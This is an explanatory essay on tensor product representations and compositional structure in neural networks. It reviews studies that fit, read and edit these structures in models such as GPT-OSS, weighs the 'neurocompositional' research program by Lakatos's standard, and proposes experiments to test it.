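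There is already good evidence that processing can be at fault. The tree machine did much worse on deeper trees when it had to learn its tree operations, although its TPRs were perfect by design. A small calculation shows why this can happen. In the earlier example, "lock" was (1, 2), the left role L was (0.6, 0.8), and the right role R was (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that a single output unit starts with weights of zero and learns to respond to "lock" on the left. Training moves its weights in the direction of the grid for that pairing. Its response to "lock" on the right is then proportional to:

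(lock · lock) × (L · R) = 5 × 0 = 0

Nothing the unit learned about "lock" on the left carries over to the right. Roles at right angles make unbinding simple, but they also make the two grids completely dissimilar. To benefit from the shared filler, the network has to unbind "lock" first and then apply what it learned to the result. If the roles overlapped, some of what it learned would carry over automatically, but the positions would be harder to tell apart.

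A network can fail on a new combination of words even when each word has appeared in each position during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied simplified networks with fixed, cleanly separated representations. A TPR meets their definition if its fillers are equally long and all its fillers and roles are at right angles. They proved that such a network's response to a new pair is just a value for the first item plus a value for the second. The network can also learn a correction for a specific pair in the training data, but it has no such correction for a new pair.

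This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose that A and C belong to one group, and D and F to another, and that the network must say whether two items belong together. All four of the following pairs are new. The network should give high scores to A with C and D with F, and low scores to A with F and D with C. If v₁ and v₂ are the values for the first and second items, then:

[v₁(A) + v₂(C)] + [v₁(D) + v₂(F)] = [v₁(A) + v₂(F)] + [v₁(D) + v₂(C)]

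The scores that should be high have the same total as the scores that should be low, so the network can't get all four right.

Such a network could in principle add numbers, but Lippl and Stachenfeld found that it may still fail because it partly memorizes its training pairs. For instance, if the right answer is 5, the network might get 4 from the separate items and 1 from a correction specific to that pair. It has no correction for a new pair, so its answer would be off. They found the same kind of failure in several deep image networks. The impossibility proof applies only when the representations stay fixed, so a network that changes them during training may escape it. Even so, compositional vectors alone are not enough for compositional generalization.

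### What is left to design

Together, these findings show that an ordinary network can have compositional encodings that no engineer built in. Building them in may still help, because language models learn from far more text than any child hears, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that learning as efficiently as people do may require a built-in tendency toward symbols. Their suggestion fits the translation experiments, in which the TP-Transformer's advantage was largest with the least data.

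If training on enough text already produces well-organized vectors, designing a better way to store structure helps less than giving networks a stronger push to use it. Smolensky and colleagues had already identified the lack of such a push as a shortcoming of their second-generation networks, and ordinary networks now seem to share it.

The evidence comes from tasks that a short symbolic program could perform perfectly, and DISCOVER uses only whole fillers in whole roles. It therefore supports the Compositionality Principle much more than the claim that a mature system also needs continuous encodings. The GPT-OSS experiment removed everything outside the TPR from the replaced vectors, and the model lost at most 2.36 points. For those tasks, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the model implemented a symbolic system with some noise. McCoy and colleagues think the deviations may instead help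 networks with the less regular parts of language. Making the same replacement while a model reads ordinary prose would test this, but researchers would first need a way to find the roles without specifying them by hand.

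## Does compositional structure make networks easier to understand and correct?

In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues promised that people would be able to diagnose a network's errors from its internal states and correct its behavior by editing those states. Their example of diagnosis used a network with built-in fillers and roles, but their example of editing used an ordinary network whose vectors happened to fit a TPR. Readability is a much weaker reason for engineers to build structure into a network if analysis can make ordinary networks readable too.

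### Roles that partly match grammar

The network used for diagnosis answers questions about Wikipedia articles, and the summarization model later reused its dictionary of roles. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, built the network by replacing one layer of an existing one. For each word, the new layer selects from 100 symbols and 20 roles and binds the selected symbol's vector to the selected role's vector. It can select a mixture, but a penalty during training pushes it toward one symbol and one role. The symbols and roles have no meaning at first, and the network is given no information about grammar.

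After training, Palangi and colleagues looked at which words the network had put in each role. Several roles resembled grammatical categories, but the match was often one-sided:

| Role | Interpretation | Words in the role that fit | Fitting words that are in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiners, such as "the" and "its" | 96% | 70% of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | Verbs and adjectives | 82% | 4% of verbs |

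A word in role 17 was fairly certain to be a verb or an adjective, but 96 percent of verbs were in other roles, so role 17 explains little about how the network handles verbs in general. Role 6 distinguished subjects from objects more clearly, at least for pronouns. It was highly active for 111 of 124 uses of "he" but only 1 of 27 uses of "him". Among the symbols, one stood mainly for occupations and another for places, while others had no meaning the researchers could identify.

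Palangi and colleagues argued that their network gained this readability without losing accuracy. It gave exactly the right answer to 66.6 percent of the test questions, compared with 67.1 percent for the original network. However, they measured that accuracy on a version with 600 symbols and 100 roles and interpreted a much smaller one, so they didn't show that the readable version was as accurate as the original network.

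### The Doctor Who error

The error diagnosis concerns the word "Who" in the name of the television character Doctor Who. The network gave "who" symbol 52 whenever it was the main question word. It should have used another symbol for the name, and did so in 126 of 169 cases, but in 27 cases it used symbol 52. A standard program for labeling parts of speech treated the name's "Who" as a question word every time.

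One of the misread questions was "What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?" The network answered "Time Lord", which describes the character and would be a sensible answer to a "who" question. Smolensky and colleagues report that the network was five times more likely to give this kind of wrong answer after misreading the name.

The original numbers are less impressive. Palangi and colleagues counted nine wrong answers after the misreading, of which four (44 percent) would have suited a "who" question. When the network read the name correctly, the corresponding figure was 9 percent. The fivefold difference therefore seems to be in the kind of wrong answer the network gave, not in how often it was wrong. Four out of nine is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 73 percent.

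The misreading was in the filler, so a network with readable word meanings and no roles could have revealed it too. The roles did provide some supporting evidence. About half of the 27 misread names were also in the role for question phrases, compared with only one of the 126 names that the network read correctly. But Palangi and colleagues didn't test whether replacing the wrong symbol with the right one improved the answers, so the misreading is a plausible but unproven cause of the errors.

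### Turning "twice" into "thrice"

Editing a network's vectors is a more direct test of what causes its behavior. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called constituent surgery and applied it to the command-following network mentioned earlier, an ordinary recurrent network that correctly followed 98.5 percent of new SCAN commands. The network compresses each command into a vector of 100 numbers before producing the actions.

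To edit a binding, the researchers first had to find out which roles the network used. Of the role schemes they devised themselves, the neighbor scheme fit best, but its TPRs could replace the network's vectors for only 44 percent of commands. The researchers therefore trained a second network to assign up to 50 roles of its own, which raised the figure to 94.8 percent.

The researchers then worked out what most of these roles meant. One occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after", a word that reverses the order of the actions. Most of the rest recorded a word's position within its half of the command. The researchers wrote rules for assigning the roles, and the rules exactly matched the second network's choices for 98.7 percent of new commands.

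Once the roles are known, an edit takes one subtraction and one addition. To change "jump twice" into "jump thrice", the researchers calculate:

code(jump twice) − W(twice ⊗ r) + W(thrice ⊗ r) ≈ code(jump thrice)

Here r is the role of the last word, and W is the table of numbers from the general TPR formula. The edit changes every number in the vector slightly, so nobody could find it by looking for a unit that stands for "twice". Given the edited vector, the rest of the network produces three jumps instead of two.

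The researchers could also make several edits in a row. In one example, they started with the vector for "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and replaced five of the eight words. The network's output changed from 13 actions to the 30 correct actions for "look right thrice after walk around right thrice". Longer series of edits also usually worked. However, the researchers only swapped words of the same grammatical type, and left "and" and "after" alone because changing either would alter the roles of many other words.

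The method found much less compositional structure in networks trained on natural language. Soulos and colleagues tried it on four networks that encode English sentences. For three of them, a bag of words, which ignores word order, fitted about as well as the learned roles. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) had reported a similar result, though with some sensitivity to structure. At that stage, people could edit structure in a small artificial language but had little evidence that they could do so in English.

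### Editing GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues extended the method to GPT-OSS in 2026. They fitted TPRs to the model's vectors with DISCOVER, then used the fitted fillers and roles to edit the encoding of a prompt and checked whether the model answered as if it had received a different prompt. For example, they replaced the binding for 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with one for 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34.

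They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 percent. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Python code | Change a letter in a list | 99% |
| Python code | Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Python code | Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
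| Changing tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Changing tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
| Changing tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |

These examples are better than average. The paper's main text highlights ten results, which average 96.4 percent. If each is one of the 31 types, the other 21 average about 87 percent. Some failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than failed edits, since GPT-OSS solves only 76 percent of the syllogisms without editing.

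Some edits, such as moving a relative clause like "who helped the doctor" from the object to the subject, require changing many bindings. In some sentences, this move also makes a singular verb plural. The model usually changed the verb too, so it was doing more than copying the edited words into new places.

### Why moving a word takes more edits than replacing it

Suppose the researchers want GPT-OSS to treat "The spy helped the poet." as if it began "The astronaut". According to the best-fitting role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. The vectors for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period therefore all contain "spy", each in a different role. A complete edit replaces "spy" with "astronaut" in all five vectors in each of the model's 25 layers, or 125 vectors in total.

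McCoy and colleagues found that editing only the vectors of the word itself was almost as successful as the complete edit. This is probably because, when a later step depends on who helped the poet, attention can retrieve the answer from the word's own vector, so the traces of "spy" left in other vectors matter little.

Moving a word is harder to do by editing only that word's vector. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the model has to treat "polite" as describing the economists. The vectors for "economists" and "stopped" should then contain information about "polite", which now comes before them. In the original sentence it comes after them, so their vectors can't contain that information. If the researchers change only the vector for "polite", the other vectors still describe the old arrangement. In the experiments, success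 rates fell substantially with only this local edit. The model apparently keeps a word's identity mostly in one place but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

The researchers also checked that their edits changed grammatical position and not just word order. Consider these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

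In both sentences, moving "popular" to the last noun shifts it from fifth to eighth place. But in the first, the word moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second, from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits affected only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence would work equally well on the other.

For sentences with prepositional phrases, edits calculated for the right kind of sentence worked at least 94 percent of the time, and those calculated for the wrong kind worked at most 7 percent. The difference was smaller for some relative clauses, where the wrong edits worked up to 61 percent of the time. The encodings therefore seem to combine grammatical structure with some information about word order.

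### Lists of features

Most other methods for interpreting language models treat a vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction in the vector space. Linear probes, like those in the Othello study, test for features that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without such a list. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's vectors from a small number of them. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each direction to work out its meaning. In one experiment, they found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model repeatedly mention the bridge.

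A list of features doesn't record how the features fit together. To avoid this binding problem, it needs a separate feature, such as "cats as subject", for every pairing of a word with a position. With 1,000 nouns and 30 grammatical positions, that makes 30,000 features, whereas a tensor product representation (TPR) needs only 1,030 vectors, one for each noun and one for each position.

The large number of features may not rule out a list of unrelated features, because a vector can hold many more features than it has entries if only a few are active at once. DISCOVER's success with withheld pairings is better evidence against such a list, because unrelated features would give no reason to expect it.

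Zhang and McCoy argue that the methods are compatible, because a TPR explains why feature directions exist. In the earlier example, the grid for "lock" in the left role was (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), and these four numbers form a direction. Multiplying them by the grid for [lock able], number by number, and adding the results gives 5, while doing the same with [able lock] gives 1. A linear probe could therefore use this direction to detect "lock" on the left. In effect, the probe unbinds the left role and compares the result with "lock" in a single step.

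Zhang and McCoy used fitted TPRs to construct versions of linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and activation patching (replacing part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input). These performed about as well as the standard versions on number sequences and simple sentences. The practical advantages were modest, such as being able to calculate the difference between two sentences from the formula instead of running the model on both. The Othello study similarly found that edits based on ordinary linear directions worked as well as those based on a TPR. A TPR's main advantage so far is that it explains how the features are related, and the evidence that it gives better control is weak.

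### The cost of a readable formula

A large advantage of sparse autoencoders is that researchers can apply them to ordinary text without deciding in advance what the features are. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had to write a separate procedure for each kind of task to identify the role of every word. They could do this because their prompts followed fixed patterns or an artificial grammar. In the syllogism task, a role might be "adjective describing the last noun of the second premise". Roles are much harder to list for an email or a news article, where a word may have several relations to the rest of the text and which ones matter depends on what the reader wants to know.

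The role-learning network of Soulos and colleagues shows that the structure a network represents can be discovered automatically, but it was designed for networks that compress their input into one vector. McCoy and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to test how a model represents structure without also having to discover which structure it represents. That was reasonable for an experiment, but diagnosing unexpected errors would require discovering the structure too.

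The analysis also takes a lot of computing time. Analyzing only six narrow tasks on GPT-OSS, a model with about 20 billion weights, took 3,000 hours, or 125 days on one graphics processor.

The formula also doesn't explain how the model produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. GPT-OSS almost certainly doesn't calculate tensor products as such, and it may use different mechanisms in different layers. If the model attaches an adjective to the wrong noun, a fitted TPR could in principle show that the encoding is wrong, but it wouldn't identify which attention head or which part of the training caused the mistake.

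A network with designed roles avoids some of these problems because researchers can directly read which role it chooses for each word. They still have to work out what the roles mean, and their interpretation can be quite incomplete, as it was for the question-answering network. GPT-OSS has no built-in roles, yet researchers have edited its structure more extensively than that of any designed network discussed here. This weakens the argument that networks need explicit TPRs to be controllable.

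### Predicting which combinations will fail

People can also use a network's vectors to predict its errors without editing anything. In a TPR, fillers can interfere with each other when their role vectors are similar. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to concepts in general. They propose that a model combines two concepts reliably when their vectors are nearly at right angles, and makes more mistakes when the vectors are similar. A summary with the same title, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute on November 6, 2026, presents this as a way to find difficult cases without first writing the test questions.

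Their measure, compositional interference, compares the vectors of all the features involved in a combination:

interference = max over i of (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here n is the number of features and each a is a feature's vector. With two features, the result is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 if the vectors point the same way.

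One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues took one vector from the prompt "author of 1984" and another from "birthyear of George Orwell", and calculated the interference between them without giving the model the combined question. They used only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. Before comparing vectors, they subtracted the average for each group of similar prompts, because otherwise the angles mainly reflected the general topic.

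In Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, accuracy was lower where interference was higher, with a correlation of −0.855. That correlation was calculated across groups of questions sorted by interference, and averaging within groups usually makes a correlation stronger than it would be for single questions. The measure also identified individual failures better than chance, and the results were similar for two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

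Another test combined facts with languages. The researchers compared the vector for an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is", with a set of directions typical of text in another language. In every language tested, the interference between the two helped predict which facts Llama-3.2-3B would get wrong. The same was true of the other two models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model learned many facts directly in Chinese, so it didn't have to combine an English fact with a separate representation of the language.

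They first studied small Transformers trained on SCAN, where they could control which commands the networks saw. Interference predicted errors there too, even after they accounted for command length and how often words had appeared together in training.

The evidence from the language models is correlational. Facts rare in the training text might have both poorly separated vectors and unreliable answers, in which case changing the angles between the vectors would not fix the errors. The method also isn't completely independent of test results, because the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to examine. And it doesn't test TPRs specifically, since the concepts have no separate fillers and roles. But unlike constituent surgery, it makes predictions about how an unaltered model will behave on questions the model hasn't yet received.

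### Correcting mistakes in ordinary use

The edits to GPT-OSS turned the right answer to one prompt into the right answer to another. Someone who wants the model to calculate with 8 instead of 3 can get the same result by typing 8. Editing a vector would be more useful if the model had misread the prompt, for example by attaching "clever" to the wrong person. Somebody would then have to read the bindings from the model's vectors, find the wrong one, and replace it. McCoy and colleagues didn't test this, because DISCOVER builds its formula from the correct words and positions, which the researchers supply.

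The success rate may also be too low for repairs that require several changes. If each edit works 90.3 percent of the time and failures are independent, five edits will all work only about 60 percent of the time. And many problems people want to correct are not bindings of one word to one position. In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues wrote that the opacity of neural networks makes problems such as socially toxic biases hard to control. A bias might affect how a model handles thousands of words, and none of these experiments attempted to remove one.

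The case for improved robustness is weaker still. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method's predictions to decide which training data to collect, such as Russian text about notable deaths if a model is likely to get those facts wrong in Russian. This is more practical than editing vectors one prompt at a time, and it doesn't require anyone to specify grammatical roles. To test whether it makes models more reliable, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the combinations the method predicts it will get wrong and another on the same amount of randomly chosen data, then compare their errors on new questions.

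## Is the roadmap a testable research program?

Defenders of the 2022 proposal can explain most unfavorable results without giving up its main idea. They can say that a plain Transformer that handles new combinations well may have learned TPRs by itself, and that a network with built-in TPRs may do badly because its processing doesn't exploit them. Some evidence supports each explanation, but a proposal that fits every outcome cannot be shown to be wrong.

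Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued around 1970 that some of this flexibility is normal. In his account, a research program has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. A single failure therefore rarely refutes a program. A program is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, at least some of which turn out to be true. It is degenerating if they only account for facts people already knew. For example, Newton's theory was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict that a comet would return in 1758.

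The hard core of neurocompositional computing is the claim that human-level intelligence needs both principles in the same encodings. The choice of roles, the binding operation and the network design belong to the protective belt.

The record is mixed by Lakatos's standard. Smolensky and colleagues explained the success of convolutional networks and Transformers only after it had happened. Zhang and McCoy also explain known facts. They assume that networks use TPRs and derive from this why linear probes and sparse autoencoders work.

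The program's best candidate for predicting a new fact dates from 1990. Smolensky argued then that researchers would still have to explain what a trained network had learned, and that this "will require the kind of analysis begun in this paper", as McCoy and colleagues recall. As far as McCoy and colleagues know, nobody looked for learned fillers and roles in a trained network until Monner and Reggia analyzed a simplified LSTM in 2012. OpenAI didn't design GPT-OSS to match TPRs, so the close fit between its vectors and TPRs is a success for the theory. The prediction was vague, though, because it didn't specify which roles a network would use or how close the fit should be.

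One adjustment to the belt also led to a successful prediction. Handwritten roles fitted the command-following network badly, so researchers used a second network to choose the roles. Edits based on the new roles then changed the command-following network's actions in the expected way. Nobody had fitted the roles to the edits, so the adjustment did more than repair the poor fit.

### Five predictions

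The proposal is easier to test as separate predictions, since some could fail while others hold.

| Prediction | Status in December 2026 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More built-in structure improves generalization at equal data and compute | Small networks give weak support, with gains usually of about a point or less at equal size | Plain networks do equally well on withheld combinations after equal training and tuning |
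| The advantage survives scale | Open, since the comparisons described earlier stop at 74.4 million weights | The advantage shrinks toward zero as the models grow |
| Networks that succeed at symbolic tasks contain TPRs | Well supported on narrow tasks, with arithmetic the weakest case | A network succeeds, but no reasonably small set of roles fits its vectors and predicts withheld pairings |
| Blended structures do work that discrete ones cannot | The main evidence is a disputed analysis of speech sounds | Rounding every blend to a whole filler in a whole role costs nothing, even on tasks where blends should matter |
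| Readable structure gives better control | Edits to GPT-OSS usually work, but nobody has shown that they beat other methods | Edits based on ordinary feature directions work as well for the same effort |

Record benchmark scores are poor tests of these predictions, because they show only that one complete system beat earlier ones, which differed from it in many ways besides structure. Smolensky and colleagues cite several such records, including one set by an image-captioning network that learns its own roles, which closely predict the parts of speech in its captions.

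Smolensky and colleagues originally made a much bolder prediction about blends. They wrote that blended sounds can explain patterns that no single theory with discrete roles can, not even a probabilistic one. Nelson's proof about rewriting such grammars with whole sounds counts against this. Defenders can still argue that the blended account is simpler or easier to learn, but they would have to say how they measure simplicity or ease of learning.

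Because the proposal is about human intelligence, it also implies that brains use something like TPRs. McCoy and colleagues see reason for optimism because TPRs fit language models, whose vectors predict brain responses to language fairly well. However, the two kinds of study used different sentences, so TPRs may not fit brain responses. Researchers could test this more directly by applying DISCOVER to brain recordings.

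### How neurocompositional is a network?

To test whether more structure helps, researchers need to know which of two networks has more of it, but they have no agreed measure. In the digit-copying experiment, Smolensky and colleagues ranked an LSTM lowest, a Transformer higher and a TP-Transformer highest. They based this ranking on the networks' designs, and it seems reasonable for those three.

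The roadmap's prediction holds less well for LSTMs and Transformers with a built-in tree structure. These should rank above the ordinary versions, but Soulos and colleagues note that they often do no better on tests that differ from their training data. Soulos and colleagues suggest that a network needs operations that respect structure as well as structured encodings. The tree machine's results support this suggestion, but it changes the prediction, since more structure alone is no longer expected to be enough.

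Ranking networks by how well TPRs fit their vectors can also give a very different order from ranking them by design. The list-reversing GRUs would rank near the bottom by design, along with the LSTM, but near the top by how well TPRs fitted them. Ranking networks by their success on new combinations would make the prediction true by definition.

The withheld-pairing score from DISCOVER might be a better measure. The digit-copying experiment offers an easy way to check, since only some of the Transformers copied every sequence correctly. Researchers could train such a group again, fit a TPR to each network's vectors using only familiar pairings of digit and position, and use the scores to predict which networks will be perfect before testing any of them. If the predictions were no better than chance, the score would not capture what separates the perfect networks from the others.

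### What a good fit rules out

Smolensky and colleagues hold that every compositional structure is a set of fillers bound to roles. This generality lets engineers encode trees, programs and sentences in the same way, but it makes the theory hard to test, because people can describe almost anything with fillers and roles. In the extreme case, they could treat each whole input as one filler in one role. Every input would then have its own vector, so a TPR could match any network perfectly on the inputs used for fitting but predict nothing about new ones.

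Even with ordinary roles, the formula leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose each filler's vector is all 0s except for a single 1, in a different place for each filler, and the role vectors work the same way. The grid for each pairing then has a single 1, in a cell that no other pairing uses. The matrix W can therefore turn each pairing into any vector, and the vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" may have nothing in common. A good fit on familiar pairings then shows only that the vector for a whole structure is a sum of vectors for its pairings, which is why the test with withheld pairings matters so much.

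There are also many rival ways to combine vectors, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys for interpretability researchers. The main family goes by the name of vector symbolic architectures. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major ones are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. Two examples show why. If a filler is (a, b) and its role is (c, d), the tensor product has the four cells ac, ad, bc and bd. Other schemes keep less:

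| Scheme | Result of binding |
|---|---|
| Full TPR | (ac, ad, bc, bd) |
| Holographic reduced representations (Plate, 1991) | (ac + bd, ad + bc) |
| Multiply-add-permute (Gayler, 1998) | (ac, bd) |

The matrix W can produce the two shorter results by adding up or dropping cells, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of these schemes. This isn't a problem for McCoy and colleagues, who are committed only to binding by multiplication and combining by addition, which all the schemes share. But the compressed schemes usually become noisier with each added item, unlike a full TPR with independent roles. Measuring how errors grow with the number of items could narrow down which scheme a network uses.

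The best reply to the charge of emptiness is that a TPR becomes a restrictive hypothesis once somebody fixes the roles, and this hypothesis often fails. For example, counting positions from the left didn't fit the list-reversing networks, and grammatical roles fitted the period vectors worse than word order did.

However, they could not have refuted the general theory. McCoy and colleagues count their hypothesis as confirmed if any TPR, even an unnecessarily complicated one, closely approximates a network. The failure of one role scheme can't refute the hypothesis, since another scheme might work. Researchers could make the hypothesis easier to refute by publishing a short list of schemes and a limit on the number of roles before they look at the vectors. McCoy and colleagues also describe simplifying a successful fit by removing parts of the formula until its accuracy drops, but they leave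 this for later work.

Their limitivism needs a similar commitment, because they take no position on which limit it refers to. The candidates include more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision and less noise. If the limit is more training, TPRs should fit copies of a model saved late in training better than early ones, and if it is larger networks, TPRs should fit larger models better. Researchers could test both predictions on Pythia, one of the seven language models in their study, which comes in several sizes with copies saved throughout training.

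### From decoding to mechanism

Decoding information from a vector doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information a vector contains from the information later computations use. Its example is human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people will categorize the object. High decoding accuracy is therefore compatible with several mechanisms, including ones that ignore the decoded information.

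*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) recommends swapping one part of a representation while leaving the other bindings alone. Researchers should predict which answer will change, because almost any damage can lower accuracy. The edits to GPT-OSS meet this standard and are much better evidence than the decoders for period vectors, but a successful edit may still fit more than one account of binding.

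In one rival account, a model gives related words a shared tag, called a binding ID. If a prompt pairs Ann with a key and Bob with a map, the model would give Ann and the key one tag and Bob and the map another. It would then answer a question about Ann by finding the item with the matching tag. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers subtract the average vector for the first tag from the model's vector for "Ann" in the question and add the average vector for the second. If the account is right, the model should then answer "map". The researchers calculate the averages from half of the names and test the edit on the other half.

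This edit could distinguish adding a tag from multiplying by a role. If the model adds tags, moving any name from the first pair to the second requires the same change:

(name + tag₂) − (name + tag₁) = tag₂ − tag₁

If it multiplies, the change depends on the name:

name ⊗ r₂ − name ⊗ r₁ = name ⊗ (r₂ − r₁)

With the vectors from the earlier example, moving "lock" from left to right adds a grid with the rows (0.2, −1.4) and (0.4, −2.8). Moving "able" adds one with the rows (0.6, −4.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). An average of such grids should work badly for fillers unlike the average.

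Yet a defender of the theory could also describe the added tags as a TPR, with the name in a "content" role and the tag in a "label" role. The experiment would then show which fillers and roles the model uses, but its result could not count against the broader theory. The experiment tests that theory only if defenders specify beforehand that names are the fillers and pairs are the roles.

### Good news for the theory, bad news for the architectures

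Finding TPRs in ordinary networks supports Smolensky's theory of representation, but it weakens the case for new architectures. The more often ordinary training produces TPRs, the less engineers gain by building them in.

Defenders of the roadmap could count either result from a plain neural network as support, by saying that it learned compositional structure if it handles new combinations and lacks that structure if it doesn't. To prevent this, researchers would have to check the network's vectors for that structure before they know how well it performs.

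The case for new architectures is stronger when it rests on how much data models need to learn. Soulos and colleagues point out that language models train on more text than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes. Role vectors reduced the training data needed for digit copying. If they saved as much in language, they would be useful even if plain networks ended up with the same kind of encodings. This claim is also easy to refute, because researchers can measure how much more text a plain model needs to match the score of a model with role vectors.

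### Experiment one: matched pretraining

A decisive comparison would pretrain three kinds of language model on the same text:

1. A plain Transformer.
2. A TP-Transformer.
3. A control that also multiplies what each head retrieves by another vector, but computes this vector from the retrieved information itself instead of from the receiving token.

The control performs the extra multiplication without labeling the information by its receiver. If it did as well as the TP-Transformer, the benefit would come from a useful kind of gate, not from roles. All three models should have the same number of weights, the same computing budget and equally careful tuning, and any other training tricks must match too. For instance, Soulos and colleagues added random noise to the sparse tree machine's word vectors to help it with new words, and the same noise might help a plain model.

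Before training, the researchers would add several hundred invented nouns to the text. Half would appear as both subjects and objects, and the other half only as subjects. The test would then use all of them as objects. Since a better model may simply make fewer errors of every kind, the result to report is the extra advantage on new combinations:

(plain error − TP error on new combinations) − (plain error − TP error on familiar ones)

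For example, if the error rates are 20 and 14 percent on new combinations, and 5 and 4 percent on familiar ones, the extra advantage is (20 − 14) − (5 − 4) = 5 percentage points.

The models could have 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 billion weights, with 20 tokens of text per weight. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in total for one model of each size. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 840 hours. Training three designs three times each at every size would take roughly 7,600 hours, about two and a half times what McCoy and colleagues used to analyze GPT-OSS. Tuning would take more time, but computing time alone doesn't explain why the main papers lack such a comparison.

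Three runs of each design might be too few, however. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two designs has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points. A one-point gain like those in earlier studies could easily be due to chance. With 32 runs of each design, the standard error falls to 0.25 points. That many runs is practical at the smallest size, where each takes less than an hour.

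If the extra advantage held steady or grew from the smallest models to the largest, the first two predictions in the table would gain their first strong support. If it shrank toward zero, engineers would have little reason to add role vectors to larger models. Proponents could still reply that second-generation designs were never expected to be enough. That reply would be testable only if they named a third-generation model that can learn from ordinary text, which the tree machines cannot yet do.

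### Experiment two: making the structure more exact

McCoy and colleagues found that their decoders read fitted TPRs more accurately than the language models' own vectors. If imprecise structure also causes failures on new combinations, making it more exact should prevent some of them. The models from the first experiment would be ideal for testing this, because the researchers know which combinations are new to them:

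1. Fit a TPR to the model's vectors for familiar combinations.
2. Give the model a sentence with a noun in a new position, and unbind the vectors it produces.
3. Replace each recovered filler with the closest known filler, and rebuild the vectors with the formula.
4. Move the model's own vectors toward the rebuilt ones by varying amounts, and let the model continue.

Suppose a model's grid for [lock able] has the rows (2.8, −0.9) and (0.5, 2.3). Unbinding the left role gives (0.96, 2.14), which is closest to "lock" at (1, 2). Unbinding the right role gives (2.78, −0.98), which is closest to "able" at (3, −1). Rebuilding the pair from these known fillers restores the exact grid, with rows (3.0, −1.0) and (0.4, 2.2). The researchers supply the positions but not the words, so this procedure can't restore a word the model has lost, whereas the formula in the decoding experiment could.

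If accuracy rises as the vectors become more exact, imprecise encoding was part of the problem. If it stays the same, the problem is more likely to be in the later layers. If it falls, the deviations may help the model, as McCoy and colleagues suspect, or the procedure may often pick the wrong filler, which the researchers can check. They should also move the vectors equally far in random directions and toward TPRs with shuffled roles.

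Editing a finished model has a drawback, since its later layers learned to work with inexact vectors. A second version of the experiment would therefore train new models to minimize:

prediction error + λ × distance from the nearest TPR

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and larger values push the vectors closer to exact structure. If zero always gave the best accuracy on new combinations, that would count against the plan to improve networks by making their structure cleaner. If accuracy kept rising with λ, the deviations would look like noise, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would have a good case that the network is best understood as a symbolic machine. The hard core of the 2022 proposal fits best with accuracy peaking at an intermediate λ, where the vectors are strongly compositional but keep some freedom to deviate. But any mild penalty can help a network generalize, so a peak would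 be convincing only if a penalty based on shuffled roles didn't produce one too.
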